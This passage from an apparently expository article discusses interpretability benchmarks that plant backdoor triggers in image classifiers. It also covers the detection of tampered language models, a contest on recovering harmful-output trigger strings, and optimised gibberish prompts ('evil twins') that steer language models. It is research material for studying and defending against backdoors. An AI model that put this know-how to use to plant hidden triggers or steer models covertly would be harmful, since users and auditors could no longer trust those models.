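| Potted plant → punching bag | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

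TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2 both found all four triggers, while the SNAFUE entry found one. Naming an object without a list of options is much harder than picking it from eight, so four correct answers are strong evidence that these methods can reveal a planted object. But the researchers who had built or chosen the methods made the guesses, and members of the public might have done worse with the same output.

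Some of the wrong guesses may correctly identify other things that lead the network to the same answers. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves usually accompany punching bags, so this network may well answer "drum" when it sees a barrel or "punching bag" when it sees boxing gloves. The organisers knew which triggers they had planted, but not everything else that produces those answers.

### How the two most successful methods worked

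*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) starts from words and tests whether the classifier responds to what they describe. It uses CLIP, which represents images and text in a shared space. The method runs the same photographs through CLIP and the classifier, then fits a linear function *h* that converts CLIP's representation into the classifier's penultimate-layer activations. It also fits a second function for the reverse conversion and penalises any change after a round trip. This penalty lets the fitting include text, although the classifier cannot process text.

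To test a concept *c*, such as "spoon", the program converts CLIP's representation of the word, **t**<sub>c</sub>, into a direction in the classifier's activations. The classifier's sensitivity to that concept for class *k* is

$$S_{c,k}=\mathbf{g}_k\cdot h(\mathbf{t}_c)$$

where **g**<sub>k</sub> is the gradient of the class score, which shows how the score would change with each activation. A large positive value means that moving the activations towards "spoon" raises the score for the class. In the penultimate layer, the gradient consists of fixed weights, so testing a new word needs no photographs once *h* is ready.

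A high score does not by itself suggest a fault, since any classifier should associate "grass" with lawn mowers. For the competition, Nicolson asked a language model for words related to each ImageNet class and scored them on both the tampered network and an untampered one trained on ImageNet. He then ranked the words by the difference:

$$D_{c,k}=S^{\text{tampered}}_{c,k}-S^{\text{untampered}}_{c,k}$$

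In an invented example, "grass" scores 0.9 for "lawn mower" in both networks, while "spoon" scores 0.6 in the tampered network and 0.1 in the other. "Grass" has the higher score in the tampered network, but "spoon" ranks first by the difference between the networks, with 0.5 against 0.

Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that make the tampered network give the planted answer but don't look like that answer. They also compared the tampered network's predictions with an untampered network's to look for side effects of the planted fault. A network trained to answer "drum" when it sees a carrot may also start to confuse drums with other things that look like carrots, and these confusions are a clue to the trigger. When choosing among patches for natural triggers, the team considered whether the network classified the patch as one of the confused classes. "Wooden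 spoon" and "flowerpot" are ImageNet class names, so the team may have taken those two guesses directly from the confusions.

Both methods therefore had help that people auditing an ordinary model may lack. Someone who downloads a network often has no untampered version to compare it with. Even with one, the comparison would help little with ordinary failures. If two networks learned from the same photographs and both mistake a bee beside a traffic light for a fly, subtracting one's scores from the other's removes the association an auditor wants to find. The comparison is better suited to finding what further training added to a network when the earlier version is available.

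Nicolson and colleagues ran an experiment on chest X-rays that shows how results look without such a comparison. They trained one classifier on the standard data and another on the same data without the patients who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker. Every collapsed lung in the second dataset therefore came with a device. They then scored 5,000 sentences from radiology reports. Of the 50 that ranked highest for "collapsed lung" with the biased classifier, 44 mentioned devices.

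For the standard classifier, 13 of the 50 did. The researchers say it is difficult to tell whether the classifier really used devices as a cue, the conversion from CLIP was inaccurate, or the gradient was noisy. With the planted bias, they could at least confirm that the scores had moved in the right direction, but for an ordinary association they had no known answer to check against.

### Why ordinary failures may be harder to name

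*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes the benchmark as a "basic sanity check", which seems the right way to use it. If people using a method cannot identify a strawberry that researchers deliberately trained the network to respond to, there is little reason to trust that method on a failure whose cause is unknown. But a method that passes this test may still fail on ordinary faults, and the organisers did not claim that these resemble planted ones.

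Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. The US programme examined a related question in language models, using detectors that classify a model as tampered with or clean but do not identify the trigger. In one set of models, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly. When Reese and colleagues tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In another set of models, which answered questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well with weak triggers as with strong ones.

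The image benchmark also shows no simple relationship between how often a trigger works and how easily people identify it. The natural triggers worked less than half the time, yet people identified three of the four from FEUD's pictures in at least 76% of cases. A weak trigger that is a distinct object may be easier to recognise than a strong one that changes the texture of the whole picture.

Reese and colleagues report that untampered models often learned misleading associations, and that detectors then wrongly flagged those models as tampered. An optimiser run on an ordinary classifier may find several such associations at once, with no indication of which one causes the errors people care about.

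More recent contests have mostly moved to language models and to other goals. In a 2024 contest, teams tried to recover trigger strings that made language models produce harmful output. According to VIPL, the winning team's research group, the main measure was "Reverse-Engineering Attack Success Rate". Judging by its name, this measures how often the strings work, regardless of whether anyone understands why. At a 2026 contest, a team from UNIST, a South Korean university, took second place with a method that detects and mitigates triggers in language models. Neither goal requires people to name a trigger, so these contests add little evidence about whether people can interpret generated features.

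### What the benchmark cannot show about hidden motifs

Every trigger in the benchmark is an object or texture that people would recognise, because the researchers wanted to test tools meant for people. They note that security researchers worry most about triggers people cannot see. The choice of recognisable triggers favours methods with strong priors, such as a generator that can draw little except recognisable objects.

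Even a correct answer does not show how the generated feature works. "Fork" may correctly name the network's trigger even if a patch that shows a fork works mainly through a fine pattern, as with the coloured balls and their sheen. The benchmark records what people name but does not test what happens when someone removes the fork from the patch and leaves the rest.

The researchers also know only the rule they used to change the labels, not exactly what the network learned from it. Photographs that contain forks often show plates and food too, so a network trained to label them as cicadas may respond partly to the plates. FEUD's caption for this trigger mentions both a fork and a plate. Of these two answers, only "fork" would be marked right, although both might be partly right about the network.

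Researchers could adapt the benchmark to test for hidden motifs by planting one. They could train one network to label any image containing a strawberry "goose", and another to do so only when the strawberry has a faint texture that people cannot see. The second network's training data would include plain strawberries with correct labels, so that the fruit alone would not trigger the "goose" label. The researchers would then generate features from both networks and ask people what the features show. If people answered "strawberry" equally often for both, their answers would not help distinguish a readable cause from a hidden one.

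## The same problem in machine-generated prompts for language models

Optimisers can produce text as well as images. A language model continues a piece of text, called a prompt, one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. When an optimiser searches for the prompt that makes a chosen continuation most likely, it often finds a string that reads as nonsense but works better than a prompt written by a person.

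*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) describes a task in which a model names the continent a place belongs to. Adding the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place's name produced more correct answers than adding "belongs to the continent of". Anyone can copy this string exactly, which is impossible with a patch described in words. But the string is still hard to describe usefully, because a copy doesn't suggest what other strings would have the same effect. The second difficulty also applies, since "Antarctica" is the only part that people can connect with the task. They may assume that it leads the model to name a continent, when the model may be responding mainly to the equals sign or the fragments after it.

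### How a search over text ends in nonsense

If *t* is the chosen continuation and *p* is a prompt with a fixed number of tokens, the program looks for

$$\arg\min_{p}\;-\log \Pr(t\mid p)$$

This objective is close to the one for an adversarial patch, but the program can't change tokens by tiny amounts as it can pixels. It therefore uses the gradient only as a rough guide to which token swaps might help, tries some of them and keeps the best. The formula has no term for grammar or meaning, and readable strings are a tiny share of all possible strings, so the search rarely produces readable text.

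Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used such a search to imitate ordinary requests. They had a chat model, Vicuna-7B, write 100 responses to each of 100 requests, then searched for a different prompt that made the same responses likely. They measured the distance between the original request *p*\* and another prompt *p* as

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\log \Pr(d\mid p^{*})-\log \Pr(d\mid p)\big]$$

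where *d* is a response to the original request. The distance is 0 if both prompts make every response equally likely. For comparison, they also showed the responses to GPT-4 and asked it to guess the request.

| Prompt | Distance from the original |
|---|---|
| Original: "Name two ways to aerate soil." | 0 |
| GPT-4's guess: "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" | 19.4 |
| Optimised: "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno" | 3.7 |

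The optimised prompt came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did for 92% of requests when the search started from that guess, and for 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a penalty on unlikely text, which works like a prior for images, produced fewer strange tokens, but the search without it came closer to the original for 70% of requests.

The soil string may be less meaningless than it looks. It contains "két", Hungarian for "two", which GPT-4's guess leaves out. A Hungarian speaker might therefore describe the string as a garbled request for two ways to aerate soil. But a model's vocabulary includes pieces of many languages, so a suitable word could easily appear by chance. Replacing "két" with "három" ("three") and counting how many ways the model lists would test this reading.

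### Order without grammar

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, measured how much structure such strings have. They searched for 20-token prompts that make Vicuna and LLaMA2 models produce exact target sentences from sources such as Wikipedia, news headlines and corporate emails. For the Wikipedia sentences, the search succeeded 30% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

They then estimated conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token when the one before it is known. For the smaller LLaMA2 model, it was 13.35 for random tokens, 13.08 for the gibberish prompts and 12.06 for natural ones, so the gibberish was about a fifth of the way from random to natural. The exact values are doubtful, because most pairs of neighbouring tokens can hardly occur more than once in so few short prompts. When measured by the probability the model assigns to the text, the gibberish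 was no different from random tokens.

On average, about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence, but prompts that contained more of these tokens were not significantly more likely to succeed. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although neither word appeared in the targets. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompts exploit associations the model learned in training. That is plausible, but the frequency of "wiki" doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing whether deleting "wiki" from successful prompts makes them fail more often than deleting other tokens does would provide better evidence.

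### Whether models process these prompts differently

Kervadec and colleagues looked inside two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, while the models answered factual questions like the one about continents. They compared prompts written by people with two kinds of machine-generated prompt: five tokens, or five lists of numbers that are fed to the model in place of tokens and don't correspond to any text.

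| Kind of prompt | Correct answers, OPT-350m | Correct answers, OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 29.5% | 28.8% |
| Machine-generated tokens | 43.4% | 46.1% |
| Machine-generated numbers | 54.9% | 58.0% |

The team recorded which internal units each prompt activated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in these units ranged from 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Prompts of the same kind that activated similar units tended to produce the same answers, but this relationship almost disappeared between prompts of different kinds.

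They also looked for words that activate the units most typical of each kind. For human-written prompts, the words were mostly ordinary ones, such as "why" and "really". For machine-generated tokens in the smaller model, many were programming terms, such as "iterator". They tentatively conclude that the models developed a distinct pathway for unnatural text as a side effect of training.

The low overlap is clear, but a separate pathway is harder to establish. A prompt full of odd fragments will activate units that respond to odd fragments, whether or not those units help produce the answer. The team allowed for this by keeping only units that the output was sensitive to, but then just four units in each model counted as typical of machine-generated tokens. The team had also selected those units because they were active with one kind of prompt and inactive with the others. Switching the units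 off and recording whether the answers changed would test the claim more directly. The overlap between human and machine prompts was somewhat higher in the larger model, and both models are tiny by current standards, so the separation may be weaker in newer systems.

If there is a separate pathway, a natural paraphrase can mislead whether it succeeds or fails. "Belongs to the continent of" might produce the same answer as the Antarctica string through different units, so its success would not confirm that the string works by conveying that phrase. The paraphrase might also fail where the string succeeds, even though both concern continents.

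The same three researchers also worked on a later paper, *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), which makes the strings look less unusual. Deleting or replacing tokens had broadly similar effects on natural and machine-generated prompts, and the team suggests that the strings exploit the way models process language in general. The two findings are compatible, since prompts can depend on their tokens in similar ways while activating different units.

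### Strings that a model can translate

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for noisy strings that models could turn back into a given text. The program shuffled the text's words, inserted exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to make two models more likely to reproduce the original when asked for a translation. In one result, "starfish", "arms" and "Carly" from a maths problem appear among fragments of code and unrelated words.

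The models recovered the exact original for 56% of short statements about fictional people and companies, and for 66% of simple maths problems. The team then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked them questions in ordinary English about the content. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

| Version of the text | Questions about fictional facts | Maths problems |
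|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised string | 80% | 54% |

In another experiment, the researchers took 1,000 instruction-answer pairs and replaced each instruction with a noisy string, leaving the answers in ordinary language. They trained three models on these pairs and compared them with models trained on the readable instructions. An automated judge preferred the noise-trained models' responses 47% to 52% of the time, where 50% means equal quality.

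That result is partly due to the answers, which were the same in both sets. On a broad collection of tests, Llama-3-8B scored 55.7% after training with readable instructions, 54.7% with noisy ones and 51.6% with none. The evidence that noisy instructions help is stronger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 76.0%, 74.8% and 63.1%.

The original text describes these strings, even though a person looking at them may not see that. But the search was designed to guarantee this by starting from the original's words and rewarding strings that translated back. When the team excluded those words, the results were much worse. A string optimised only to produce a certain output may not have a translation. A model asked for one may still write a fluent sentence, and that interpretation would need testing like any other.

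It is uncertain what the models use in these prompts. When Duan and colleagues deleted tokens from the optimised strings one at a time, words from the original usually affected the model's internal state more than the noise did. Yet the optimised strings worked far better than the same words shuffled, so either the search found a more helpful order or some of the noise contributes. Deleting the noise while keeping the remaining words in their optimised order would help separate these explanations. The meaning also seems to depend on context. The model's representation of a noisy string became more like that of the original after the model had processed the question, so a translation may not hold across questions.

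### Testing a reading of a prompt

Researchers can take text apart more cleanly than images because a prompt consists of separate tokens. Rakotonirina and colleagues tested 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation, and about two of the ten tokens were unnecessary on average. In tests by Cherepanova and Zou, deleting one token at random broke over 70% of prompts. The two results are consistent because a random deletion usually removes a token that matters.

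Deletion tests on prompts need controls, as filter tests on images do. Cherepanova and Zou found that removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the LLaMA2 prompts, but removing any two or more tokens broke over 90%, so punctuation may be no more important than anything else. Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten nearly all of their natural prompts, by 61% of the tokens on average, so nonsense prompts are not the only ones with tokens that have little effect on the model's output.

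Replacing a token shows more than deleting it, provided the researcher tries many replacements. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with a placeholder for an unknown word. This usually changed the responses to optimised prompts more than the responses to natural ones, and they concluded that even the garbled tokens matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position and found that about three quarters of the original tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and seemed to act as fillers. Others had only a few, often with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The placeholder may itself have been disruptive, as a blurred square is in a sharp photograph, but Melamed and colleagues also used a more sensitive measure, which registers changes in the probability of every response.

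The last token was the hardest to delete or replace. It often led naturally into the first word of the continuation, so it is fairly easy to interpret. The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important. These had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. Experts can evidently pick out some of the important tokens, but these researchers had seen the continuation as well as the prompt, and picking out a token is easier than explaining what it contributes.

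The most convincing replacements change the output in a predictable direction. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This is good evidence that the model used the meaning of the city's name, since a hidden motif in the token would not be expected to produce the right country. Such clear cases are uncommon. Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the continuation, and in 59% of those cases the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one.

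Shuffling a prompt's tokens tests whether it is just a list of keywords. The Pythia-6.9B prompts were not, because shuffling destroyed the continuation almost completely, even when the last token stayed in place. But shuffling tokens also breaks up multi-token words, so shuffling whole words would be a fairer test. Melamed and colleagues found that optimised prompts were less sensitive to order than natural ones in the Pythia models and more sensitive in Mistral, with no clear difference in Vicuna.

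Testing a natural phrase with the supposed meaning is the textual counterpart of pasting a traffic light beside a bee. One phrase is not enough, because small differences in wording can change the distance a lot. In the soil example, GPT-4's guess has nearly the right meaning but a distance of 19.4. A paraphrase of the nonsense string with a distance of 15 would therefore not refute the reading. Researchers could write twenty paraphrases of the original request, measure their distances from it, and see whether paraphrases based on the reading fall within the same range.

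Trying a prompt on another model helps only if the researcher also tries the prompt's readable words alone. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimised on Vicuna-7B to other models and asked GPT-4 to rate how well the responses answered the original requests. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 prompts and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B. But the searches had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, and "aerate soil" is still in the soil string. Any competent model might respond to those two words with advice on aeration. If "aerate soil ways" got equally good ratings, the transfer would be evidence that the readable words matter, but it would be little evidence about the rest of the string.

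More recent work has returned to readable prompts. *BayesPrompt* (2026) compares sampling with optimisation as ways of finding them. Readable prompts would be easier to describe, but people could still be wrong about which words improved the result. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examines the successive edits that optimisers make to prompts, using about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and whether the answers were correct. The association between a kind of edit and the model's performance varied across groups of tasks. Because the study is observational, it cannot establish that an edit caused the change in performance that followed.
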